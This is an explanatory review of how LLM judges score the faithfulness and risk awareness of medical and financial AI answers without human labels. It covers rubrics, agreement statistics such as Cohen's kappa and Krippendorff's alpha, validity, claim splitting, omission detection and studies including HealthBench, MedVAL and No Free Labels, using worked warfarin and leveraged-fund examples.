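# Scoring the faithfulness and risk awareness of AI answers without human ground truth

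## What is being scored, and what is missing when there are no human labels?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that researchers prompt to score or classify another model's answer. The practice spread because open-ended answers are hard to mark any other way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that expert marking in medicine is slow and expensive, and that older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which reveals little about whether the medicine is right. Banks have the same difficulty. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) draw on their work checking AI systems for financial institutions and observe that an answer to a customer may be correct but incomplete, or concise but omit the risks.

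In both fields, researchers ask judges to score faithfulness and risk awareness, among other qualities. The judge works from a rubric, which is the written criteria and scale that a person or a model uses to score an answer. Often there are no human labels, meaning no physician or finance professional has judged the same answers, so the scores depend only on the judge and the rubric.

### Two answers and three qualities

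Take a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, who has a sore knee and asks whether ibuprofen is all right. The model that answers has a passage from a hospital leaflet to work from. The patient and the answer are inventions, but the passage follows a real leaflet from University Hospital Southampton: patients should check with a pharmacist before buying ibuprofen, because it may increase the risk of bleeding, and should take at most five 500 mg tablets of paracetamol in 24 hours. The model replies:

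> It's best to check with a pharmacist before you buy ibuprofen. Occasional paracetamol is fine, as long as you take no more than five 500 mg tablets in 24 hours.

An answer is faithful if the source supports everything it states. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts an answer as unfaithful if it contradicts the source or adds a clinical claim that the source does not support. Leaving something out or refusing to answer does not count as unfaithful. The warfarin answer passes because the source supports everything it states, and omitting the word "bleeding" does not count against it.

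This greatly lowers the score for risk awareness, which is whether an answer names the risks that matter, states uncertainty and says when to seek help or hold off. A patient who already has ibuprofen at home won't need to buy any, so they have no reason to ask a pharmacist and don't know why it would matter. The NHS gives firmer advice in *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, which is that patients should not take ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor has agreed.

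An answer is factually correct if it is true, whether or not its source supports it. Nothing in the warfarin answer is plainly false. But the NHS page has a different paracetamol figure, with a warning about taking more than four tablets in 24 hours for longer than a few days. If the judge were given that page instead of the leaflet, the figure of five would lose its support, even though the answer had not changed. If the model had added "avoid St John's wort", the addition would be true, since the NHS gives the same advice, but the answer would be unfaithful because the leaflet passage names no particular herbal remedy.

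The other example comes from finance. A retiree asks about moving savings into a leveraged fund, one that promises a multiple of the return on a share index. The model has no source and replies:

> The fund gives you twice the return of the index, so if the index gains 2% over four months, you gain about 4%. It doubles losses too, and a bad year could take a large part of your savings. Speak to a financial adviser before you commit any money.

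The opening sentence is wrong. Most such funds aim for twice the *daily* return and reset every day. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, from staff of the US securities regulator, gives a real case in which an index gained 2% over four months while a fund seeking twice its daily return fell 6%. If an index at 1,000 falls 10% to 900 and then rises 10% to 990, it loses 1%. The fund, also starting at 1,000, falls 20% to 800 and then rises 20% to 960, so it loses 4% even though it met its target on both days. FINRA's *The Lowdown on Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Products* (2022), from the body that oversees US brokers, gives the same calculation and urges people with a medium or long horizon to consider carefully whether these products suit them.

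The answer does give sensible warnings, though. It mentions large losses and tells the retiree to hold off and see an adviser. It would probably pass a general risk-awareness rubric, but it would fail one written by someone who knows the product, because it omits the risk specific to these funds, which is that a saver can lose money while the index rises.

The faithfulness of the retiree's answer can't be measured until somebody supplies a source. The answer is unfaithful to the SEC bulletin, but its claim about doubling is faithful to a sales page with the words "twice the return of the index", even though the claim is false. *Orbit AI* (2026), on systems that answer questions from company documents, also notes that a response can be faithful but incorrect, and that it can contain the expected answer alongside unsupported claims.

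A system can also earn a good faithfulness score by saying little. The model in *MAM-AI* at first told users to see a doctor on 32.7% of a set of Kenyan clinical questions, and its answers contained 13.9% of the key facts. A new prompt cut those deflections to 3.2% and doubled the share of key facts to 27.9%. In a companion test, where the model received the right guideline passages, the same prompt raised the rate of unfaithful answers from 2.6% to 3.3%. LLM judges produced all of these figures, so their exact sizes are somewhat uncertain, but the rise in unfaithful answers makes sense because a model that says more has more chances to go beyond its source.

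This field uses its terms inconsistently. Many papers call both falsehood and unfaithfulness "hallucination", and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the published classification schemes overlap. "Faithfulness" also has an unrelated meaning, which is whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates this meaning from faithfulness to the input, and *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests this kind of faithfulness on clinical questions.

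### From an answer to a number

A script puts the question, the answer, the source if there is one, and the rubric into a prompt and sends it to the judge. The judge returns a verdict, often with an explanation. The script extracts the verdict and combines it with others into a score. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) list the main variations in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. The judge may grade one answer, compare two, or rank several, and it may or may not receive a reference answer (one known to be correct).

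The most prominent medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a median of 11 criteria per conversation. A grading model, originally GPT-4.1, receives a conversation with one criterion at a time and returns "met" or "not met" with an explanation. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this procedure. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for undesirable content. A response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points.

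Here is that arithmetic on the warfarin answer, with an invented rubric.

| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to check with a professional about ibuprofen | +8 | Met |
| Names bleeding as the risk | +6 | Not met |
| Offers paracetamol with a limit | +4 | Met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent help | +2 | Not met |
| States that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin | −8 | Not met |

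The answer earns 12 of 20 points, a score of 0.60. If we delete the two criteria about bleeding, the same answer earns 12 of 12 and scores 1.00. The judge makes no mistake in either case. The scores differ because whoever wrote the rubric decided beforehand how much bleeding matters.

Experts may write separate criteria for each question, as for HealthBench, or one general scale for all answers. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a finance benchmark, uses a general 0-to-5 scale for compliance awareness. A 4 requires clear risk awareness, while a 2 covers answers that omit key legal warnings or make absolute investment claims such as "guaranteed returns". One grader might give the retiree's answer a 4 for its plain warning about losses, while another might give it a 2 because "gives you twice the return" is an absolute claim.

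Writing criteria for each question takes a lot of expert time, so researchers also have models generate rubrics, which people sometimes revise. Claude Fable 5 helped Flathers and colleagues draft the rubric that sorted HealthBench conversations by topic, and the researchers set and finalised the criteria. Without that human step, the rubric's contents depend on the drafting model's knowledge. If that model makes the same error about leveraged funds as the model that answered the retiree, it will write no criterion about daily resets for the judge to check. Li and colleagues warn that judges may share failure modes with the models they evaluate, and a generated rubric is another way shared errors can affect the score.

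A good rubric helps. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of professional finance tasks, the judge's scores correlated with human experts' grades at 0.204 without the rubric and 0.627 with it. The researchers could measure that gain only because experts had graded the same work.

### Reliability and how to measure it

Reliability is how consistently repeated scorings, or different scorers, give the same result. The obvious measure is the percentage of answers on which two raters agree, but it overstates reliability when one verdict is much more common than the other.

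Suppose two raters each mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Both say safe on 70 and both say unsafe on 10. They split on the remaining 20: on 10 of them only rater A says safe, and on the other 10 only rater B does. Observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.80. But each rater says safe 80 times in 100, and two raters who handed out verdicts at random in those proportions would often match by luck. Both would say safe with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and unsafe with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

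$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. So 80% agreement is only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Suppose rater A is a physician whose labels serve as the standard, and rater B is an LLM judge. The physician finds 20 answers unsafe and the judge flags 10 of them, so its sensitivity, the share of unsafe answers it flags, is 0.50. Its specificity, the share of acceptable answers it passes, is 70 out of 80, or 0.875. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with this physician 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

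Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. If the two raters had agreed on 40 safe and 40 unsafe answers and still split on the other 20, agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would drop to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.60. For this reason, Flathers and colleagues used a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, when their clinicians reviewed a set in which one verdict dominated. Kappas from studies with very different shares of bad answers are hard to compare.

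Plain kappa also penalises a 3 against a 4 as much as a 1 against a 5, which matters for rubrics with ordered levels. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a study of how LLM agents handle conflicting records about a person, two annotators gave 2,780 pairs of scores on a five-level rubric. Their scores matched exactly on 59.1% of pairs and were within one point on 85.8%. Weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones, was 0.71.

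Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for more complicated data. It divides the average disagreement among raters who scored the same answer by the disagreement expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. It works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can count near misses on an ordered scale as smaller disagreements. Social scientists commonly look for 0.80 or more and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. Alpha can differ widely within a single rubric. For three LLM judges in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), it was 0.71 on the severity of dosage statements and 0.19 on high-alert medication.

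### Validity

Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is named after and supports the conclusion people draw from it. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error lowers reliability by making scores vary between runs, while systematic error lowers validity by pushing scores in the same direction every time. Averaging over more runs does not remove systematic error.

A rubric has content validity if it covers the quality it is meant to score. The warfarin rubric without its bleeding criteria lacks content validity. Someone who knows the subject can check this by reading the rubric carefully, without any labelled answers.

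Criterion validity is whether the score matches an outside standard, such as physicians' labels for the same answers. (The "criterion" is that standard, not an item in a rubric.) Establishing this kind of validity requires human labels or some record of what happened to the people who followed the advice.

Construct validity is whether the score behaves as the quality should. Chehbouni and colleagues use the term more broadly, for a family of seven properties that includes the other two kinds, but the narrower sense is useful because it suggests an experiment. Swapping the two sentences of the warfarin answer should not change its risk-awareness score, while deleting the sentence about the pharmacist should lower it.

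*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on seven judges in four domains. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only wording or layout, while others changed the correct verdict, for instance by widening the population that a claim covered or by removing a hedge. Both kinds are needed because a judge that never changed its verdict would score perfectly on the harmless edits. The researchers asked each judge for a graded score and applied their own cut-off, set so that verdicts stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The 31.9% figure depends on the cut-off, and a looser one could catch more real changes but would also produce more false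 alarms.

All seven judges were also better at detecting when a claim had been made broader than when it had been made more certain, by an average of 12.1 percentage points. This is worrying for risk awareness, which depends heavily on hedges and conditions. However, the edits were to scientific claims, and the results may differ for advice to patients or savers.

A kappa between two judges would not reveal any of this, because it measures only whether they respond alike, and they may be responding alike to the wrong thing. Models with similar training share blind spots, so they can agree on a wrong answer, which Payzun and colleagues call the "agreement illusion". If three judges all wrongly treat a leveraged fund as doubling the index's return over four months, they will all pass the retiree's answer.

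Judges with no false beliefs can also fail together if they are asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating agents in which a judge looked for statements incompatible with the facts, and researchers used the count to measure hallucination. The judge also counted statements in which an agent correctly reported a colleague's mistake, because such a report has to repeat the mistake. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the error under the same scoring, so a better model would not have helped.

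Judges can also agree on how models rank but disagree on how high they should score. The three judges that Flathers and colleagues used ranked 20 models almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.926 and 0.947. Yet on a scale from 0 to 1, the most lenient judge scored about 0.12 higher on average than the strictest. That difference may not matter when choosing between models, but it does when deciding whether a model is good enough to put in front of patients. The judges' agreement about the ranking can't be used to determine which level of scoring is right.

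The usual remedy is to have people rate a sample of the same answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe the standard procedure, in which several people rate each answer and the evaluators merge those ratings into one label, then count how often the judge matches it. Guerdan and colleagues also argue that a single right label may not exist when a criterion is ambiguous. Having another model supply the labels costs less, but those labels also need checking. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when deciding which of their edits really changed the correct verdict. They point out that if a model had decided, the experiment would have tested a model against itself. They gave the decision to human annotators, required agreement of at least 0.75, and used models from three separate families to write, verify and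 judge the edits.

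## Can a judge tell whether an answer is faithful to its source?

An LLM judge can often detect when an answer adds or changes information, but it is much worse at detecting omissions. The usual way of turning its verdicts into a score hides further problems, which are easiest to see by doing the calculation by hand.

### From claims to a score

The most common procedure has four steps. A model splits the answer into short claims that each state one thing. A search tool or the judge finds the source passages relevant to each claim. The judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the source. A script then divides the number of supported claims by the total.

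Here are the first three steps for the warfarin answer and its leaflet passage.

| Claim | Evidence in the leaflet | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A patient on warfarin should check with a pharmacist before buying ibuprofen | The same advice | Supported |
| Occasional paracetamol is fine for this patient | A daily limit, which implies that smaller amounts are allowed | Supported |
| The limit is five 500 mg tablets in 24 hours | The same limit | Supported |

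The score is 3 out of 3, or 1.0. A stricter judge might mark the second claim as absent, because the leaflet contains a limit but no statement that paracetamol is "fine". That would lower the score to 0.67.

Suppose the model has the whole leaflet and writes a longer answer with ten claims. The leaflet supports nine of them, so the score is 0.9. The tenth claim, that a few days of ibuprofen are safe if the patient takes it with food, could lead to a serious bleed. The score would also be 0.9 if the tenth claim were that supermarkets sell paracetamol, which the leaflet doesn't mention either. The average doesn't reflect the severity of harm, which risk-awareness scores are meant to measure. Padding also raises the average. With ten more harmless, supported claims, the dangerous answer would score 19 out of 20, or 0.95.

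Omissions don't change the score. If we delete the sentence about the pharmacist from the original warfarin answer, two supported claims remain and the score is still 1.0, even though the patient asked about ibuprofen and the answer no longer mentions it.

The faithfulness score also depends on the formula used to calculate it. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), which describes a set of language models for financial work, the judge has a fourth label, "ambiguous", for claims with unclear or partial support. The judge's prompt converts the share of supported claims into a grade from 1 to 5, but the published faithfulness score counts ambiguous claims as faithful. An answer with five supported claims, four ambiguous ones and one unsupported one would get a grade of 2 out of 5 but a published score of 0.9.

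One alternative is to fail any answer that contains an unsupported claim. This rule catches the ibuprofen claim, but it also fails the answer about supermarkets. Many benchmarks assume that their human labels follow this rule, and *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether they do. Five LLM judges labeled every sentence in four collections of summaries, where each summary already had one human label. On two collections, all five judges' sentence labels correlated better with the human labels when averaged than when combined by the strict rule. On the other two, this was true of three judges. A reviewer then checked 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries that people had called faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. People seem to forgive one bad sentence in a mostly good text, so a judge that does the same will look accurate when researchers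 compare its verdicts with human labels.

### Splitting an answer and finding the evidence

Splitting answers into claims works well on encyclopaedic text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from answers about people, science and geography. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from, and 13 needed surrounding context to make sense.

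Medical advice is harder to split into claims because it is full of conditions and instructions. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that a doctor may recommend a specialist if the tests are rare or uncommon. FActScore, a popular method that its developers tested on biographies, turned this into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and "they" may recommend a specialist. The original sentence doesn't make the first two claims, and the third has lost its condition. The paracetamol sentence in the warfarin answer could easily lose its limit in the same way, leaving "occasional paracetamol is fine", which is different advice.

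Huang and colleagues wrote a new splitting prompt, with medical examples and instructions to keep conditions attached. They tried it on 300 answers that doctors had posted on Reddit and a model had expanded. Two annotators checked the claims from three answers by hand and judged 28 of 39 (72%) valid, compared with 14 of 75 (19%) for FActScore. Three answers is a very small sample, but the prompt changed the scores across all 300. The table gives the average share of claims that a verifying model accepted, for each splitting method and each standard of truth. VeriScore, another existing method, extracts far fewer claims.

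| Splitting method | Claims per answer | GPT-4o's own knowledge | The doctor's original post | Medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% | 81% | 45% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% | 93% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82% | 94% | 65% |

The answers are the same in every row. In the column for the doctor's post, which is the closest to a faithfulness score, the choice of splitter changes the result by 13 percentage points. With GPT-4o's own knowledge as the standard, it changes the result by 50 percentage points. VeriScore's scores are high partly because it checks so little. It found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers, and the researchers left those answers out of its average.

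A search can miss the relevant evidence even when the claim is well formed. In one example, a chatbot tells a massage therapist that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks off physically demanding work after the removal of a wrist cyst. The search returned studies of a different wrist operation and of cyst removal in military personnel. These studies didn't contradict the claim, but they gave no general recommendation, and the verifying model could only choose between true and false. It answered "false", so a gap in the search counted as an error in the answer. Huang and colleagues found that missing passages were the main reason for wrongly rejected claims. The model also wrongly accepted vague claims, because they loosely matched many documents.

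A judge can also accept a whole statement because the evidence supports one part of it. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes this happening when the model did not split a statement with several parts into separate claims. For example, a judge could accept the claim that a leveraged fund "resets daily and doubles the index's return over a year" when the source passage only covers daily resets. However, *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each smaller claim had its own matching evidence and reliable labels, but could make no difference or make results worse when the evidence was coarse or the labels were noisy.

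A faithfulness score can mislead even when the judge makes no mistakes, because a true statement that is absent from the source counts against the answer. Adding the St John's wort warning to the warfarin answer, for example, would lower its score from 3 out of 3 to 3 out of 4. That is reasonable for a hospital that wants its chatbot to repeat only approved leaflets, but it is a poor guide to which answer serves the patient better.

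Researchers can avoid that penalty by checking claims against a much larger body of knowledge, but then they are measuring factual correctness instead of faithfulness. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, take this approach with a system called FAITH. GPT-4o extracts claims in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "dry cough – is a symptom of – bronchiectasis". The system looks up both terms in a medical knowledge graph, a network of 3.4 million concepts with more than 23 million links between them, and finds the shortest path from one to the other. It scores the claim by that path:

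$$W = \frac{S}{D}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{u_{m+1}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{e^{100\,c_j}}{u_j}$$

Here $m$ is the number of intermediate concepts on the path. $S$ is the average similarity in meaning between the links on the path and the relation in the claim, so a path through a "contraindication" link should give little support to a claim that a drug treats something. $c_j$ is how central the $j$th intermediate concept is in the network, and $u_j$ is how closely the $j$th link tends to go with the claim's relation. Each intermediate concept adds a term to the sum, which lowers the score, and very general concepts lower it most. The answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

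To test the system, 20 UK clinicians each rated five answers to questions from a pool of 16. At least two clinicians rated each answer, so the test covered at most 50 answers. The clinicians agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.64. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with their judgments, the highest of any method compared. BLEU-4, an older measure based on shared wording, had a correlation of 0.081. Clinicians also picked out the most incorrect claim in each answer they had marked down on factuality. In 83.6% of cases, that claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims.

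These are good results for a small test, but the system drops any claim whose terms it cannot find in the graph. If it dropped the dangerous ibuprofen claim, the score would average only the other nine. Dose limits and conditions are also hard to express as a subject, a relation and an object, and the warfarin answer depends on both.

### What the answer leaves out

Improving these steps will not make a faithfulness score sensitive to omissions, because the procedure starts from what the answer states. Huang and colleagues say that methods of this kind cannot measure omitted information. The natural remedy is to ask the judge whether anything important is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests how well that works.

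They studied AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. In three published audits by human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in such notes. The researchers built pairs of notes that differed in one respect. In 293 pairs, one note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 pairs, one note had an added or altered fact. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance level.

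Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A judge that gave a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness alone scored exactly 0.500 on omissions, as expected from the definition of faithfulness. But judges did almost as badly when the prompt told them to check for completeness, which the definition does not explain. On single notes, with no twin for comparison, the yes-or-no faithfulness judge flagged 9.6% of notes with an omission and 8.9% of clean ones. Adding completeness to its instructions raised those figures to 40.3% and 31.8%, so it flagged many more notes of both kinds but was little better at telling them apart. The researchers also run a faithfulness judge in their own production system, and it scored 0.518 on omissions.

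Their explanation is that a false statement gives the judge some text to point at, whereas an omission gives it nothing. So they reversed the procedure: list the facts in the source, then check whether each one appears in the note. For the warfarin answer, the list would have three items:

- check with a pharmacist before buying ibuprofen (present)
- ibuprofen may increase the risk of bleeding (missing)
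- take at most five paracetamol tablets in 24 hours (present)

This gives 2 out of 3 and identifies the missing warning.

Reversing the procedure helped only partly. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. Another, which did everything in one prompt, caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. Most of these tests used a single GPT-family model, and the eight basic judges could not use extended reasoning. A Gemini-family judge that could use it caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, using one of the ordinary prompts. The absolute figures may therefore improve with better models, but the gap between omissions and added errors remained.

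It is still hard to decide which facts belong on the list, because a good answer to one question shouldn't repeat an entire leaflet. Fox and colleagues tried a simple version that listed about 62 facts per consultation and required the note to cover them all, and it flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) instead uses summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs were in wide use to train a model to predict which sentences of a patient's record clinicians tend to keep. The model then flags any such sentences that an AI summary leaves out. It predicted the clinicians' choices better than a prompted LLM judge did.

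This assumes that clinicians' own writing is a good guide to what matters. But when Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger collection, missing facts were the most common kind. These were consultation notes rather than hospital summaries, but a model that learns from what clinicians include will also learn to omit what they habitually forget.

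An answer can also be faithful but too vague to act on. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that faithfulness metrics check whether the source broadly supports an answer, but not whether the critical details are present and correct. The paper deals with natural hazards, where an engineer who asks about flooding needs to know the place, period and intensity. Similarly, "Be careful with painkillers while you take warfarin" is faithful to the leaflet and would score 1.0, but it doesn't specify which painkillers or what dose.

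Their own specificity score only partly fixes this. Judges check whether each claim states the hazard, location, timeline and intensity, and whether the source supports those details. But the formula averages only the details an answer mentions, leaving out location, for example, if the answer never gives one, so an answer that correctly names the hazard and gives no other detail would get full marks. To penalise a missing detail, someone has to decide beforehand that the answer needs it.

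### Medical judges against physicians

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that grade a whole text at once instead of averaging over claims. The judge compares a model's output with its input, lists the errors and assigns a risk level from 1 (no risk) to 4 (high risk). Twelve physicians used the same scale to grade 840 outputs from six tasks, which included summarising radiology reports and translating hospital records into Spanish.

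The researchers also developed MedVAL, a way to train judges without physician labels. GPT-4o writes a clean output and a deliberately damaged one, then grades both without access to the intended level of damage. Only examples whose grades closely match the intended damage go into the training set, which kept 1,131 of 2,000 in this study. This filter removes botched examples, but probably also many subtle errors, because when GPT-4o doesn't detect an error in its own output, it gives the wrong grade and the example is dropped.

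Training raised the judges' average F1 score for separating safe from unsafe outputs from 66% to 83%. (F1 combines the share of unsafe outputs that a judge catches with the share of outputs it flags that really are unsafe.) Most of that gain came from one small model, which rose from 15% to 81%. The average of the other four rose from 79% to 83%. GPT-4o, the best judge before training, fell from 85.8% to 84.9%. Its specificity improved from 0.86 to 0.91, but its sensitivity fell from 0.84 to 0.79. It therefore missed about 21 in every 100 unsafe outputs after training, up from 16 or 17, which is arguably a change for the worse in a safety check.

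The study also found that GPT-4o was not meaningfully worse than a single physician on the 90 outputs that more than one physician had graded, 15 from each task. The physicians agreed well overall on the risk levels of those outputs (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85), but less well on the task of condensing a patient's question (0.56).

MedVAL is probably the most useful of these tests because physicians graded every output, but there are two reasons for caution. First, it measures something broader than faithfulness. Its error categories include omissions, and one of its tasks gives the judge a medication question with no source text, so the judge has to rely on what it already knows. Second, the researchers asked the model to put errors into about three quarters of the outputs, and more than half of the test set ended up unsafe. If only 5% of outputs were unsafe in everyday use, and untrained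 GPT-4o kept the same sensitivity and specificity, then out of 1,000 outputs it would catch about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 132 of the other 950, so fewer than one in four of its flags would be correct.

Many evaluations have no physicians to compare with, so researchers sometimes use several judges instead. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three models mark hallucinations and omissions in chatbot answers to mental health questions. The models also labeled, yes or no, whether each answer advised managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or referral. Their average kappa on these treatment labels was 0.118, barely better than chance. The study gives only average counts for hallucinations and omissions, so how well the models agreed on faithfulness is unknown. The low kappa is still a bad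 sign, because spotting whether an answer tells someone to see a clinician ought to be easier than finding hallucinations and omissions.

One of the models assigned two of the three labels to nearly every answer. The disagreement also affected the study's conclusions. When the researchers compared answers to two styles of patient message, the less detailed style led to significantly more advice to see a clinician according to one judge's labels, and significantly less according to another's labels for the same answers. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how far they agree, particularly when there are no human labels, which is a sensible way to expose a fragile result. The three models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and stronger judges would probably agree more often.

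### Financial documents

No study appears to adequately test whether faithfulness judges agree with expert labels on financial documents. The closest studies each lack something important.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, come closest to the right task. They used questions about company filings with the US securities regulator, had a model write answers with nine kinds of error, and ran a judge on 4,086 of them. The judge missed 5.3% of invented regulatory claims, 6.8% of wrong numbers and 38.2% of reasoning errors. It missed 46.8% in the worst category, which imitated the errors in an existing benchmark. It was also more likely to miss errors in answers that differed greatly from the correct one than in answers with small edits. The high miss rate for reasoning errors is worrying for financial advice, where a bad inference from correct figures may do more damage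 than a wrong figure.

However, the labels came from a separate automated check, not from finance professionals. The judge's overall accuracy was 80.2%, but about 89% of the answers contained an error, so a judge that flagged every answer would have been right more often. A revised prompt reached 95.6%, but the researchers designed it after studying the judge's mistakes on the same examples, and it also gave the judge the correct answer to compare against. In the benchmark the study used, unfaithful answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0, so a judge could do fairly well by looking only at length.

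Finance experts did supply labels for *FAITH* (2025), a financial benchmark unrelated to the medical system of the same name. For each of 1,124 pieces of text from company reports, they marked whether the report contained enough information to work it out. All three LLMs tested agreed on 914 of these, and they matched the experts on 902 of those. When only two of the three labeled the information as present, the experts agreed with them in 12 of 35 cases. This is encouraging evidence that models can find relevant information in a filing, at least when they all agree, but it doesn't show that they can judge how an answer uses that information.

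In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, three finance professionals reviewed a tenth of the judged items across 21 tasks, with kappas between 0.64 and 0.84. The paper describes the kappas as agreement between annotators, so they may measure how much the experts agreed with one another rather than with the judge. The tasks also cover much more than faithfulness.

Other studies use a judge's verdicts as the labels. For summaries of financial texts, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines two GPT-4.1 judgments and counts a summary as hallucinated if either one finds an error. Its error categories usefully include omitted qualifiers. The answer the retiree received about the leveraged fund has this fault if the source is the SEC bulletin, because it shortens "twice the daily return" to "twice the return". A judge that checks each claim has a fair chance of catching this, since the shortened claim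 is in the answer and the bulletin contradicts it. If the answer had never mentioned the fund's return target, the judge would have no claim to check, and the retiree would still not know that the fund can lose money while the index rises.

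## Can a judge grade an answer to a question it cannot answer itself?

A judge that cannot answer a question usually grades answers to it poorly, unless someone gives it a correct answer to compare them with. A judge of faithfulness has a source to read, but the retiree's question about a leveraged fund came without one, so the judge must already know that these funds reset daily. The clearest test of judges that lack such knowledge comes from finance.

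### Finance questions with expert answers

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) uses 160 questions with reference answers, written by nine analysts at a financial services company. Each question took about an hour to write, clean and verify. One concerns a company that leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. Accounting rules let the company spread the cost of such low-value items evenly, at $10,500 a year. After nine months, the expense is therefore $7,875, even though the company has paid only $3,000.

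The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot questions. Six models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 answers received three human labels of "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". The analysts graded the finance answers strictly, so one wrong step made the whole answer wrong. The researchers then dropped 14% of the answers because the labels showed no consensus or most of the graders were unsure, so the results describe the clearer cases. In the data released with *No Free Labels*, for example, one answer about two types of pension plan has one "correct" and two "not sure" labels.

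Five of the six models also served as judges. They graded single answers and picked the correct answer from pairs with one correct and one incorrect. Each judge worked with no reference, its own answer as the reference, or a human-written reference. Experts had also graded the judges' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

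| Task | GPT-4o's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pairs | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Single answers | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single answers | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o judged pairs of answers fairly well without a reference when it had answered the question correctly, and poorly when it hadn't. A human reference closed most of that gap. GPT-4o's own wrong answer seems to have made its judging worse, although the margins of error around the two scores, 0.30 and 0.16, overlap slightly. The other four judges followed a similar pattern. Phi-4, a smaller model, had a kappa of −0.08 on questions it had got wrong, slightly worse than chance. With a human reference, its kappa was 0.75.

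A good reference can matter more than the size of the judge. In grading single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B had an overall kappa of 0.63 when given human references, while the much more capable GPT-4o had 0.47 without any.

Single answers are the more realistic test, since evaluators rarely know in advance that exactly one of two answers is right. GPT-4o's kappa there was only 0.46 without a reference, even on questions it had answered correctly. (The 0.59 and 0.81 in the last column mostly reflect different mixes of correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o's F1 scores for those two groups were 0.86 and 0.84.)

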